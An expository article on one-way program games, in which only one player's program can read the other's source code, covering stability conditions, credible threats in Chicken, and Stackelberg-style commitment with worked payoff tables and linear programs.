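# Program games in which only one side can read the other's code

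## Games, programs, and reading in one direction

In a program game, each player submits a computer program, and the programs then choose the moves. A program may read the other player's source code before choosing, so its move can depend on that code. Most of the theory, which goes back to the 1980s, assumes that each program reads the other. In a one-way program game, only one program receives the other's code. Something similar happens when a company publishes the code of its software agent and deals with customers who publish nothing.

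The *reader* is the party whose program can inspect the other's code. The *read party* is the one whose code is inspected and who cannot inspect the reader's. The *base game* is the game the two programs play, with its moves and payoffs. Which outcomes are stable, and which party ends up better off than if neither had read the other's code, depend heavily on the base game, so it makes sense to start with a few base games and what happens in them when neither side reads.

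### Four games without reading

A payoff table lists what each player gets for every pair of moves. In the four tables below, the reader chooses the row, the read party chooses the column, and the reader's payoff comes first. For now, "reader" and "read party" are only labels for the two positions.

The best-known of the four is the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives a computing version in which two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both do better if both open their space than if neither does, but each does best by keeping their own space closed while the other's is open.

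| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | -1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, -1 | 0, 0 |

A *best response* is a move that gives a player the highest payoff, given the other player's move. If the read party cooperates, the reader gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the read party defects, the reader gets -1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Defecting is therefore the reader's best response either way, and the same is true for the read party because the table is symmetric. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing only its own. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium here. Mutual cooperation would give both players 2 instead of 0, but it is not an equilibrium because either player could get 3 by switching alone.

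A player's *security level* is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. *Maxmin Strategies*, a set of game theory course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, also calls this the maxmin value or safety level. Each strategy has a worst possible payoff, and the security level is the highest of these. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the worst payoff is -1 from cooperating and 0 from defecting, so the security level is 0 for both players. No Nash equilibrium gives a player less than its security level, since the player could otherwise gain by switching to the strategy that guarantees it.

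In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each decides whether to swerve.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Here each driver's best response is to do the opposite of the other. Against a driver who swerves, going straight yields 4 and swerving yields 3. Against one who goes straight, swerving yields 1 and going straight yields 0. There are therefore two equilibria: the reader goes straight and the read party swerves (4, 1), or the reader swerves and the read party goes straight (1, 4). Each player prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves, and the payoffs alone don't determine which one occurs.

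Chicken has a third equilibrium, in which each driver uses a *lottery*, or mixed strategy, choosing a move at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose the other driver swerves with probability one half. Swerving then gives 3 half of the time and 1 the other half, while going straight gives 4 half of the time and 0 the other half, so both moves average 2. A fair coin toss is therefore as good a response as any, and two coin-tossing drivers are in equilibrium. Each gets 2 on average, and they crash a quarter of the time. Both would be better off if both swerved, but that pair of moves isn't an equilibrium. The security level in Chicken is 1 for each player, which always swerving guarantees.

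The trust game comes from *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024). Bob asks Alice to lend him $100,000 for an investment that will make a profit of $40,000. If she lends him the money, he can split the profit with her or run off with the loan. Alice is the reader and Bob, who will act through a robot, is the read party. Payoffs are in thousands of dollars.

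| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | 20, 20 | -100, 100 |
| **Walk out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If there is any chance that the reader trusts, the read party does better by defecting. It gets 100 instead of 20 if the reader trusts, and 0 either way if the reader walks out. The reader should walk out against a defector, so the reader walks out in every Nash equilibrium and both players get 0.

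Once the reader has walked out, the read party's move no longer affects anyone's payoff, so it may as well cooperate some of the time. If it cooperates with probability *p*, trusting gives the reader an expected payoff of 20*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 120*p* − 100, which is positive only when *p* is above 5/6. The equilibria are therefore all the cases in which the reader walks out and the read party cooperates with probability at most 5/6. The payoffs are the same in all of them. The security level is 0 for both players, because the reader can always walk out and the read party cannot make it stay.

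The last game is the commitment game from *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023). It has no story, and its moves are up, down, left and right, so D here means down, not defect.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **D** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The read party does better with L in both rows, getting 3 instead of 2 in the upper row and 1 instead of 0 in the lower. The reader can work this out, so it expects L and plays D, which gives it 2 instead of 0. The only Nash equilibrium is (D, L), with payoffs (2, 1). This is the reader's best outcome in the table, but the read party would prefer either outcome in the upper row.

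In this game, a lottery raises the reader's security level. The read party can guarantee itself 1 by playing L. The reader can get 0 from either U or D, so neither move alone guarantees it more than 0. But if the reader plays U with probability 2/3 and D with probability 1/3, it averages 2/3 against L (a one-third chance of 2) and 2/3 against R (a two-thirds chance of 1). No other lottery has a better worst case, so the reader's security level is 2/3.

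### Two programs that read each other

Tennenholtz starts from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions to run and a file that other programs can read and compare with other files. Suppose two players submit programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each program can read the other. A player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

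When both players submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ and the other player's program defects, so the player who switched gets at most 0. So neither player gains by switching. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players' choices are programs. The payoffs in the base game are the same, and defecting is still the best response to any fixed move. But a player can no longer defect while the other keeps cooperating, because a program that defects has a different text, and the other program responds to the text.

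The trick predates its name. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Oesterheld (2022) traces it to work by Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, and to a 1998 book by Ariel Rubinstein.

Tennenholtz also proves more generally that, for any base game, a pair of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when the players could produce it by each choosing a strategy in the base game and it gives each of them at least its security level. To reach such a pair, both players submit the same program. It contains the move or lottery each player needs to produce those payoffs, along with a punishment for each player, which is the strategy the other side can use to hold that player's payoff down as far as possible. Each copy of the program checks which player it is acting for. If the two texts match, it plays that player's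 part; otherwise, it punishes the other player. Tennenholtz calls the payoff to which a player can be held down its threat point. In a two-player game with lotteries, this equals the security level, by von Neumann's minimax theorem.

This allows many outcomes that the payoff tables rule out when neither side can read the other's code. In Chicken, both players can swerve for (3, 3), because the program goes straight when the texts differ and a deviator then gets at most 1. In the trust game, (20, 20) becomes stable because the reader's copy walks out if the read party submits a different program, and the read party's copy defects if the reader does. In the commitment game, both (2, 1) and (1, 2) are possible. The read party's best outcome, (0, 3), is not possible, because the reader can guarantee itself 2/3.

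The old outcomes remain possible alongside the new ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two programs that ignore their input and always defect are still in equilibrium. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove more generally that any pure-strategy Nash equilibrium of the base game remains an equilibrium when the players submit programs that always make those moves. Mutual reading therefore makes cooperation possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma but does not guarantee it.

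Cooperating only when the programs' texts match is also brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one player adds a comment to its code, the two programs defect on each other, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. In later designs, each program instead proves something about the other or simulates it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) studies the simulation approach.

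### Only one program reads

All of this requires each player to read the other's code. In a one-way program game, Tennenholtz's program would not work for the player whose code is read. It starts by comparing its own text with the other player's, but it never receives the reader's code, so it cannot reward the right code or punish the wrong code.

Duclaux and colleagues formalize this by giving each party a map that determines what information its program receives about the other program. The map can deliver the exact program, or it can deliver the same thing whatever the other side submits, in which case the party is in effect choosing a move in the base game. A one-way program game combines these two extremes, with full information for the reader and none for the read party. If both sides move once and at the same time, the read party's program, however long, amounts to a single move or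 a lottery over moves. The reader's program can still look for a particular text in the other program, or work out what the code will do and choose its move accordingly.

The simplest version of the set-up assumes that reading uses no resources, that the reader makes no mistakes, and that the code shown is the code that will play. The last assumption holds almost automatically in Tennenholtz's model, because a single computer receives both programs and runs them. Elsewhere it has to be assumed. Kovařík and colleagues mention in their 2023 paper that the other party might hand over fake source code, or change the code after sharing it.

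If a program makes a random choice, even a perfect reader of its code may not learn which move it will make. *Reading the lottery* means learning only the probabilities of the program's moves, while *reading the draw* means learning the exact move it will make. Kovařík and colleagues call these mixed-strategy and pure-strategy simulation, and illustrate them with a rock-paper-scissors robot that plays each move with probability one third. Reading the lottery doesn't help the robot's opponent, because all three moves are equally likely. An opponent who reads the draw knows which move is coming and wins every time.

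The distinction applies only to randomness inside the program. If a player rolls a die first and then submits a program that can only play rock, either kind of reading reveals the move.

Being able to read the other side's code can help or hurt the reader. In rock-paper-scissors, the reader gains if it can see the other side's random draw. But the other side's code is fixed before the reader responds, so a side that knows it will be read can choose its code with that response in mind. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer let the reader decide whether to give up some payoff for a prediction of the other side's move. They found base games in which this option makes both parties better off and others in which it makes both worse off. In other games, one party gains at the other's expense, and sometimes the party that gains is the one that cannot read.

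## Which outcomes are stable when only one program reads

In a one-way program game, a read party that submits a deterministic program is in effect choosing a move in the base game. The reader chooses a function that assigns a move to every program the read party might submit. Both parties submit at the same time, and only the reader's program sees the read party's code, when it runs. The people who wrote the reader's program therefore choose it without seeing that code, which matters for threats.

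The reader has more options than the read party because it can choose any function from the read party's moves to its own. If each player has two moves, there are four such functions. With four moves each, there are 4⁴ = 256.

The game theorist Nigel Howard studied this construction in 1971 under the name "metagame". (J. V. Howard, who described text-matching programs in 1988, is a different person.) A metagame replaces one player's moves in an ordinary game with all the functions from the other players' moves to that player's own moves (Ille, *The Theory of Conflict Analysis*, 2013). When that player is the reader, the metagame is the one-way program game with deterministic programs.

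### Two conditions for stability

Call a pair of moves stable if some pair of programs plays it and neither party gains by submitting a different program. With deterministic programs, a pair of moves is stable exactly when it meets two conditions:

- **Best response:** the reader's move is a best response to the read party's move.
- **Security:** the read party gets at least its security level, counting only what single moves can guarantee.

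Let *a* be the reader's move, *b* the read party's move, and u₁ and u₂ their respective payoffs. The conditions for stability are u₁(*a*, *b*) = max over *a′* of u₁(*a′*, *b*), and u₂(*a*, *b*) ≥ max over *c* of min over *a′* of u₂(*a′*, *c*).

Both conditions are necessary. If *a* is not a best response to *b*, the reader can gain by submitting a program that plays a better response to *b* whatever code it reads, because the read party's program takes no input and still plays *b*. If the read party gets less than its security level, it has some move *c* whose worst payoff is higher than its current payoff, so it gains by switching to *c* however the reader's program responds.

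These two conditions are also sufficient. Take any pair (*a*, *b*) that meets both, and let the read party submit a program that plays *b*. Let the reader submit a program that plays *a* against any code that plays *b*. Against code that plays some other move *c*, the reader's program plays whichever move leaves the read party worst off. The reader can't gain by switching programs, because only its response to *b* affects the result and *a* is already its best response. If the read party switches to *c*, it gets the worst payoff that *c* allows, which is at most its security level and so at most its payoff from (*a*, *b*).

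The reader's program could also respond differently to two codes that play the same move, for instance because one contains a comment. This adds no stable outcomes, since the proof uses only the worst outcome each move can lead to.

The read party's move need not be a best response, because a change in its code can change the reader's move too. In the trust game, (20, 20) meets both conditions, although the read party would get 100 by defecting against a reader that kept trusting. So does (1, 2) in the commitment game. Neither outcome is an equilibrium when nobody reads.

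Howard's theory makes the same distinction without using numbers. Of the tests Ille lists for whether an outcome is stable for a player, the strictest is that the player has no better move while everyone else's moves stay fixed. The loosest is that the player has no move that would leave it better off whatever the others do. In a one-way program game, a stable outcome has to pass the strictest test for the reader but only the loosest for the player being read.

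The read party's program may also choose its move at random. If the reader reads the draw, randomising does not raise what the read party can guarantee itself, because the reader's program can punish each move as it comes up. The read party's average payoff is then an average of what the single moves would have earned. If the reader reads only the lottery, the lottery replaces the move in both conditions: the reader must best-respond to the lottery, and the security level is the most the read party can guarantee by randomising.

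Rock-paper-scissors, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth -1, illustrates the difference. When the reader reads the draw, the read party can guarantee itself only -1, so every outcome in which the reader wins is stable. When the reader reads only the lottery, the read party can guarantee itself 0 by playing each move with probability one third. With any other lottery, the read party averages less than 0 against a best-responding reader, so equal thirds is the only stable lottery.

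### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Defecting is the reader's best response to either move, so neither outcome in which the reader cooperates is stable. If the reader defects and the other player cooperates, the payoffs are (3, -1), which leaves the other player below its security level of 0. Mutual defection is therefore the only stable outcome, as it is when neither player reads the other's code.

Randomizing between moves doesn't help. Defecting earns the reader 1 more than cooperating whichever move the read party makes, so the reader defects against any mixture. A read party that cooperates with probability *q* therefore averages -*q*, and it does best by never cooperating.

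The reader cannot use its advantage to set up a bargain. Suppose its program copies the other program's move, cooperating with code that cooperates and defecting against code that defects. The read party's best choice is then to cooperate, for 2 instead of 0. But the reader would do better with a program that always defects, because the read party's program would still cooperate and the reader would get 3. The read party's program can't respond to this switch, because it never sees the reader's code.

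Adding one more level of functions makes mutual cooperation stable. The read party then also chooses a function, from the reader's programs to moves, and it can choose one that cooperates if the reader's program copies and defects against any other. A reader that submits a different program then gets at most 0, and a read party that defects against the copying program gets 0 instead of 2. Howard shows in *Prisoner's dilemma* (1976) that cooperation is an equilibrium of the full metagame, and he offers this as a descriptive solution, not a normative one. But the read party's function takes the reader's program as its input, so each side must be able to read the other's code.

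Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, assumes that both players predict each other perfectly, so neither can change its move while the other's stays fixed. Fourny's method eliminates every outcome that gives a player less than it can guarantee itself, then repeats the test on the remaining outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it first eliminates the two outcomes in which only one player defects. Cooperating then guarantees 2, the payoff from mutual cooperation, so the method also eliminates mutual defection, which pays less. With one-way reading, only the reader's move depends on the other player's, so this argument for cooperation does not apply.

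### How well hidden the reader has to be

The best-response condition can still hold when the reader's code is partly visible. Duclaux and colleagues model partial visibility with transparency maps, which give each program a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. A player has what they call undetectable deviations if it can always swap its program for another that looks the same to the other side and plays any move the player likes on the input it actually receives. They prove that such a player best-responds in every equilibrium where the parties don't randomise over programs. As in the argument above for the reader, the other side receives the same information after the swap, so its move stays the same, and a player that was not already best-responding would gain.

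In a one-way program game, only the reader can change its program undetected. The other player's program receives the same input whatever the reader submits, whereas the reader's program can read any change in the other player's code. If both players could change their programs undetected, the stable outcomes would be exactly the single-move Nash equilibria of the base game.

Suppose the read party knows only how the reader's program behaves on a list of test inputs. As Duclaux and colleagues point out, the program can still do anything on inputs outside the list, so testing deters only if the program can't tell a real encounter from a test. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a reader could publish any number of tests in which its program cooperates and still defect against the read party's code. To rule this out, the read party would need to see a test on its own code.

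A player can have undetectable deviations only if, for each thing the other side might observe, at least as many of the player's programs look that way as the player has moves. Under full transparency, no two programs look the same, so no player with two or more moves has undetectable deviations.

The same paper uses a Prisoner's Dilemma with eight programs to test how much information cooperation requires. A program cooperates if it assigns a high enough probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with, and its "caution" is the threshold. Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. With signals about behaviour and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, and a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared at 0.48. With a caution of 1, cooperation required full transparency. The two programs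 were equally transparent to each other in these runs, so the thresholds don't show how much information the read party alone would need.

### Chicken

In Chicken, the reader has four deterministic programs. Two ignore the code, one does the opposite of what it does, and one copies it. The table gives the payoffs against code that swerves and code that goes straight, with the reader's payoff listed first.

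| Reader's program | Code swerves | Code goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Always swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Always straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Do the opposite** | 4, 1 | 1, 4 |
| **Copy** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |

Three cells are equilibria. If the reader always goes straight, the other driver does best to swerve, which gives (4, 1). If the reader always swerves, or does the opposite of the other driver, the other driver does best to go straight, which gives (1, 4). Mutual swerving, which two-way reading can sustain, is not an equilibrium here because the reader's best response to a driver who swerves is to go straight.

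The stable outcomes are the same two lopsided ones as without reading, but they depend on different kinds of program. The reader gets 4 only with a program that would go straight even against code that goes straight, and so crash. If the reader instead reads the code and does the opposite, the read party goes straight and the reader gets 1.

If the reader can read only a lottery over the other party's moves, more outcomes become stable. Let *q* be the probability that the read party swerves. The reader gets 1 + 2*q* by swerving and 4*q* by going straight, so swerving is a best response as long as *q* is at most one half. The read party then gets 4 - *q*, which is above its security level of 1. Every such lottery is stable, from (1, 4) at *q* = 0 to (2, 3.5) at *q* = 1/2, provided that the reader's program goes straight against all other lotteries. At exactly one half the reader is indifferent,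 and if it randomises too, further outcomes are stable, including (2, 2), where both drivers toss a coin. Above one half the reader goes straight and the read party gets only *q*, which is below its security level unless it swerves with certainty, so the only stable outcome there is (4, 1).

Steven Brams's *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983) studies an all-knowing player facing an ordinary one who is aware of the other's omniscience. It covers the 78 structurally different games with two players, two moves each and a strict ranking of the four outcomes. In six of them, including Chicken, neither player has a move that is best whatever the other does, and omniscience leads to the ordinary player's best outcome, which is an inferior one for the all-knowing player. In two more games, the result is the ordinary player's second-best outcome and ranks lower still for the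 all-knowing player. Both players would prefer another outcome in those two games, but if the ordinary player made the move that leads to it, the all-knowing player would respond with a move that gives it an even better result.

Gizmodo's *Why an omniscient foe will always lose a game of chicken* describes a game between a human pilot and an all-knowing alien. The alien can see that the human won't swerve, so it has to swerve itself. The human doesn't need to be clever to win this way. A commenter in the forum thread *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* observes that a rock resting on the gas pedal can beat any intelligent opponent at Chicken. In *Paradoxes of Rationality*, his 1971 book on metagames, Howard concluded more generally that "to be rational in two-person games is usually to be a sucker."

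Brams thought the all-knowing player could avoid the paradox if the rules let both players keep making moves and countermoves after their first choices. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, disagrees and argues that the paradox has no resolution in normal games, where each player chooses once. One-way program games are normal games, so Brams's solution doesn't apply to them. But the player who reads the other's code can avoid the paradox another way, if its own program can be relied on to crash.

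### Would the reader really crash?

A response is credible if the reader would still want to carry it out after seeing the code. Going straight at a driver who is also going straight is not credible, since it gives the reader 0 when swerving would give 1. If the reader's response to every code has to be credible, the only program left in the table is the one that does the opposite of what the read party does. The read party then chooses between a payoff of 1 and a payoff of 4, so the result is (1, 4), the read party's best outcome. The result is the same if the reader reads only the lottery, because the reader swerves whenever *q* is below one half and the read party gets the most at *q* = 0.

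Kovařík and colleagues assume in their 2023 model that a reader that learns the other side's move always best-responds, and they acknowledge that this limits where their results apply. Under this assumption, the one-way program game becomes one in which the party being read commits first, as in the theory of optimal commitment. The assumption doesn't always determine a single outcome, because the reader may have two equally good responses that the other party values differently. Such ties have probability zero if the payoffs are drawn at random.

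There is a good argument for the requirement even though the reader fixes its program in advance. Doing the opposite is never worse than always going straight, and it is better against code that goes straight. If one read party in a hundred goes straight, the program that always goes straight averages 3.96 and the program that does the opposite averages 3.97. The difference is tiny, but always going straight has no offsetting advantage, because the read party never sees the reader's program and can respond only to what it expects that program to be. Actually building in the threat therefore risks a crash without making the read party more likely to swerve.

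Kovařík and colleagues have a result that points the same way. If the reader earns even a small reward for reading, it always reads, and the only equilibria left are those in which the read party in effect commits first. In Chicken, that eliminates (4, 1). At a price of exactly zero, (4, 1) survives, because a reader that expects the other driver to swerve loses nothing by driving straight without looking. (A small cost of reading would favour the driver who doesn't look.)

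The opposing argument is that nobody ever has to decide whether to carry out the threat, because the reader's owner chooses a program before any code arrives and the program then does what it was written to do. If the read party is going to swerve, a program that always goes straight earns 4, and no other program earns more. The credibility requirement applies to decisions made after seeing the code, and on this view there are none.

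Economists have studied the same question with hired agents instead of programs. A principal signs a contract with an agent, who then plays the game, and the other side knows that there is a contract but not what is in it. In Chicken, the reader could hire a driver and pay him only for going straight, so that he goes straight even when it means a crash. *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2008) summarises earlier work, which found that unseen contracts can support any Nash equilibrium outcome of the original game, as long as the parties can't renegotiate them. This holds even under sequential equilibrium, a stricter standard that requires every player to act optimally at every point of the game. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2004) studies the closest match to one-way reading, where only one party can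 delegate and the other can't see the contract. It finds that a party may delegate for purely strategic reasons. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* shows that when both sides can sign contracts, they can support the Nash outcomes that give each player more than its individually rational payoff. The read driver in (4, 1) gets exactly that payoff, so this result doesn't cover that outcome.

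The contract results show that (4, 1) can survive a strict test of rationality, but not why the read party should expect it. A contract that pays the driver to respond sensibly would earn the reader just as much when the other side swerves, and more when it doesn't. Unless the read party has a reason to expect a stubborn program, the credible outcome (1, 4) looks like the better prediction. It might expect one after watching the same program crash into others, but then the program is no longer really unseen.

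Which outcomes are stable also depends on whether the reader's owner can intervene. The contract result requires that nobody can renegotiate. For programs, this means that nobody can patch the reader's program after it reads the code and before it moves. An owner who sees a crash coming and can change the program will do so, and the party whose code is read can count on that. Gerratana and Koçkesen find that renegotiation narrows the set of outcomes that contracts can support, but that in a large class of games some outcomes resting on non-credible threats remain.

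The conflict analysis of Niall Fraser and Keith Hipel (1984), the successor to metagame theory, has its own credibility requirement, under which a player's response counts as a sanction only if that player strictly prefers the result. Yet (4, 1) is stable in this theory, because players never make a move that is immediately worse for them in the hope that the other will then adjust. Going straight at a driver who is going straight is such a move. Ille lists the exclusion of these moves among the theory's restrictions and suggests that one might wish to allow such "tactical" choices. A driver who knows that the other car will read its code and swerve has good reason to go straight.

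## Why being read can make a party the leader

In Chicken, a reader that responds sensibly to the code it reads will swerve if that code goes straight, so a readable driver that goes straight gets a payoff of 4. The same reasoning applies to any base game and explains how readable code can be an advantage.

### The argument and its assumptions

The argument makes four assumptions:

- The read party cannot change its code after the reader has seen it. A party that hands over fake code, or swaps the code later, breaks this assumption. Sticking to a commitment can also become unattractive once the reader has moved, as for Parfit's hitchhiker, a stranded traveller who promises to pay for a lift and has no reason to pay after arriving.
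- The reader learns what the code will do. It may misread the code, or decide not to look if looking costs something. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games even a small cost of looking removes the advantage of committing.
- The reader best-responds to what it has learned. A program that would rather crash than swerve does not.
- The read party expects all this when it chooses its code, and knows the reader's payoffs well enough to predict the response. A party that doesn't expect anyone to read its code may write code that a reader can exploit.

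When all four conditions hold, the read party can predict how the reader will respond to any program it might submit. It therefore submits the program that leads to the outcome it likes best among those in which the reader best-responds. The read party leads even if both parties submit their programs at the same moment, because only the reader's move depends on the other side's code.

The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg analysed this kind of advantage in 1934, arguing that a firm competing with one rival benefits if it can commit to a production quantity (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024, *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*). Game theorists now call a game a Stackelberg game when one player, the leader, commits first and the other, the follower, sees the commitment and best-responds.

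According to *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016), a Stackelberg model requires that the leader cannot back out of its commitment and that the follower sees the commitment before moving. An announcement is not enough, because if the leader would rather do something else whatever the follower does, the follower will expect it to break its word. Code can meet both requirements if the follower reads it before moving and the leader cannot change it afterwards.

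Code can also commit a party to more than one move. If the party whose code is read moves after the reader in the base game, its program can specify a reaction to each move the reader might make. The reader then chooses its best move given all of those reactions.

### The commitment game when one side reads

The commitment game shows the whole argument at work. The reader chooses the row, and its payoff comes first.

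| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **D** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

When neither party reads the other's code, the reader plays D, the read party plays L, and the payoffs are (2, 1), with the reader's listed first. Playing R instead of L lowers the read party's payoff by 1 in either row. But a reader that sees R in the code switches from D to U, which raises the read party's payoff by 2 in either column. Committing to R therefore gives the read party a net gain of 1, and the payoffs become (1, 2).

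If the reader can see the probabilities in the read party's program but not the outcome of the random draw, the read party can do better still. Let *p* be the probability that the read party's program plays L. The reader then expects 1 − *p* from U and 2*p* from D, so U is a best response as long as *p* is at most 1/3. While the reader plays U, the read party expects 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. This increases with *p*, so the read party sets *p* to 1/3, the highest value at which U is still a best response.

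| Read party's code | Reader's response | Reader gets | Read party gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | D | 2 | 1 |
| R | U | 1 | 2 |
| L with probability 1/3, R with probability 2/3 | U | 2/3 | 7/3 |

The reader's payoff of 2/3 equals its security level, the most it could guarantee itself without reading. In any game, a reader that best-responds gets at least its security level, whatever the other side commits to.

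The lottery doesn't help if the reader can see the result of the draw. The reader then plays D when the program is about to play L and U when it is about to play R, so the party being read averages *p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is never more than 2. Kovařík and colleagues (2024) reserve the name Stackelberg game for the version with lotteries and call the version with single moves a pure-commitment game.

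A follower can know the leader's lottery without reading any code. Sauerberg and Oesterheld mention followers who have observed how often the leader makes each move but cannot see what it will do this time. Airport security works in a similar way. *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games* (Letchford, 2013) describes ARMOR, a system that has scheduled vehicle checkpoints and canine patrols at Los Angeles International Airport since 2007. Someone who watches the airport long enough can learn how often each road has a checkpoint, but not where the next one will be.

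Kovařík and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that the ability to read the other party's code can hurt the reader in the commitment game, even though nobody forces it to read. When reading is free, there is still an equilibrium in which the reader plays D without looking and the read party plays L. But this equilibrium is no longer "trembling-hand perfect", which roughly means that it no longer survives small mistakes. If the read party ever plays R by accident, a reader that looks does slightly better than one that doesn't, and a read party that expects the reader to look will commit to R. The reader would be better off if it could prove that it can't read the code.

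### Finding the best commitment

In a game with two moves on each side, the best lottery is easy to work out by hand. For larger games, Conitzer explains a method that he and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2006. For each of the reader's moves, the method finds the best lottery for the read party among those to which that move is a best response. The read party then commits to the best of these lotteries.

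Each step is a linear program, which means that it maximises a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. For a reader's move *a*, the unknowns are the probabilities *p*(*b*) of the read party's moves, which are at least 0 and add up to 1. The program is:

- maximise Σ *p*(*b*) u₂(*a*, *b*), the read party's average payoff,
- subject to Σ *p*(*b*) [u₁(*a*, *b*) − u₁(*a′*, *b*)] ≥ 0 for every other move *a′*, so that the reader is willing to play *a*.

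The commitment game needs two of these linear programs, one for each of the reader's moves. For U, the read party maximises 3*p*(L) + 2*p*(R) subject to *p*(R) − 2*p*(L) ≥ 0, and the solution is *p*(L) = 1/3, with a value of 7/3. For D, it maximises *p*(L) subject to 2*p*(L) − *p*(R) ≥ 0, and the solution is *p*(L) = 1, with a value of 1. Since 7/3 is higher, the read party commits to the lottery that makes the reader play U. In some games, a reader's move is not a best response to any lottery, so the linear program for that move has no solution and the method skips it.

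The method is fast because computers can solve linear programs in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. Trying every lottery on a grid is much slower, since ten moves with probabilities in steps of one percent give about 4.3 trillion lotteries. Conitzer notes that no polynomial-time algorithm was known for finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game. Knowing that the other side will read and respond can therefore make the read party's problem easier to solve.

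The weakness of this solution is that the reader is indifferent at the best lottery. Against one third L and two thirds R, both U and D give it 2/3. If it chooses D, the read party gets 1/3 instead of 7/3. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that this is typical. If the payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one there is a single best commitment. It is either a single move with only one best response or a lottery to which the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off.

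The read party's average payoff is linear in the probabilities it assigns to its moves. As long as the reader's response stays the same, the read party therefore gains by shifting probability in one direction until it has none left to shift or the reader is about to change its move.

The remedy is to stop slightly short of that point. In the commitment game, a read party that plays L with probability 0.3 gets 2.3, only 1/30 less than the maximum, and the reader loses 0.1 by playing D. Bulinski and colleagues warn against stopping too close to that point, because a follower that is careless or willing to accept a small loss can then harm the leader a lot.

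### When leading cannot hurt

Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove that in a two-player game, a leader that can commit to a lottery that the follower reads does at least as well as in any Nash or correlated equilibrium of the game without commitment. In a correlated equilibrium, the players receive coordinated advice. If several responses are equally good for the follower, the leader's payoff can fall anywhere in an interval, so the theorem compares sets of payoffs. Most of these results fail with three or more players.

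The claim about Nash equilibria has a short proof. Take any equilibrium and let the leader commit to its own part of it. Every move the follower uses in the equilibrium is a best response to this commitment. At least one of those moves gives the leader as much as the follower's mixture did, since the leader's payoff from the mixture is an average over those moves. In most games, the leader can adjust its probabilities very slightly so that this move becomes the follower's only best response.

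In Chicken, for example, two drivers that toss coins get 2 each on average. A read party that commits to going straight slightly more than half of the time makes swerving the reader's only best response and gets a little more than 3.5. (It does better still by always going straight, for 4.)

In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of moves at random from a known distribution and privately tells each player its own move, and neither player gains by disobeying. In Chicken, a mediator could draw each of the three outcomes without a crash one third of the time, giving each driver an average payoff of 8/3. A linear program can find the best correlated equilibrium for one player. Some of its constraints make the leader willing to obey, and others do the same for the follower.

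Conitzer observes that a committed leader doesn't need a reason to obey, so its own constraints can be removed, which never lowers the maximum. In 2011, Conitzer and Dmytro Korzhyk proved that with two players there is always an optimal solution in which the follower receives the same advice every time, so the leader can commit to an ordinary lottery without a mediator.

None of this holds for a leader that can commit only to a single move. In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin. The reader wins 1 from the read party if the sides match and loses 1 to it if they differ. When neither player can read the other, both toss their coins in equilibrium and average 0. If the read party commits to one side, the reader shows the same side, and the read party gets -1, which is less than its equilibrium payoff.

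Committing to a fair toss restores the 0, provided that the reader can't see how the coin will land. More generally, by the minimax theorem, committing to the best lottery neither helps nor hurts in any game where one side's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used a game with this kind of commitment in their theory. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2016) describes it as a game in which one player chooses a lottery and the other responds knowing the lottery but not its result.

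Leonardos and Melolidakis also prove that if the best commitment is a single move, then that move and the follower's response form a Nash equilibrium of the base game, as long as the game has no coincidental ties. If they didn't, the leader would prefer some other move against the follower's response, and it could shift a little probability to that move without changing the response. This would improve its payoff, so the single move would not be the best commitment.

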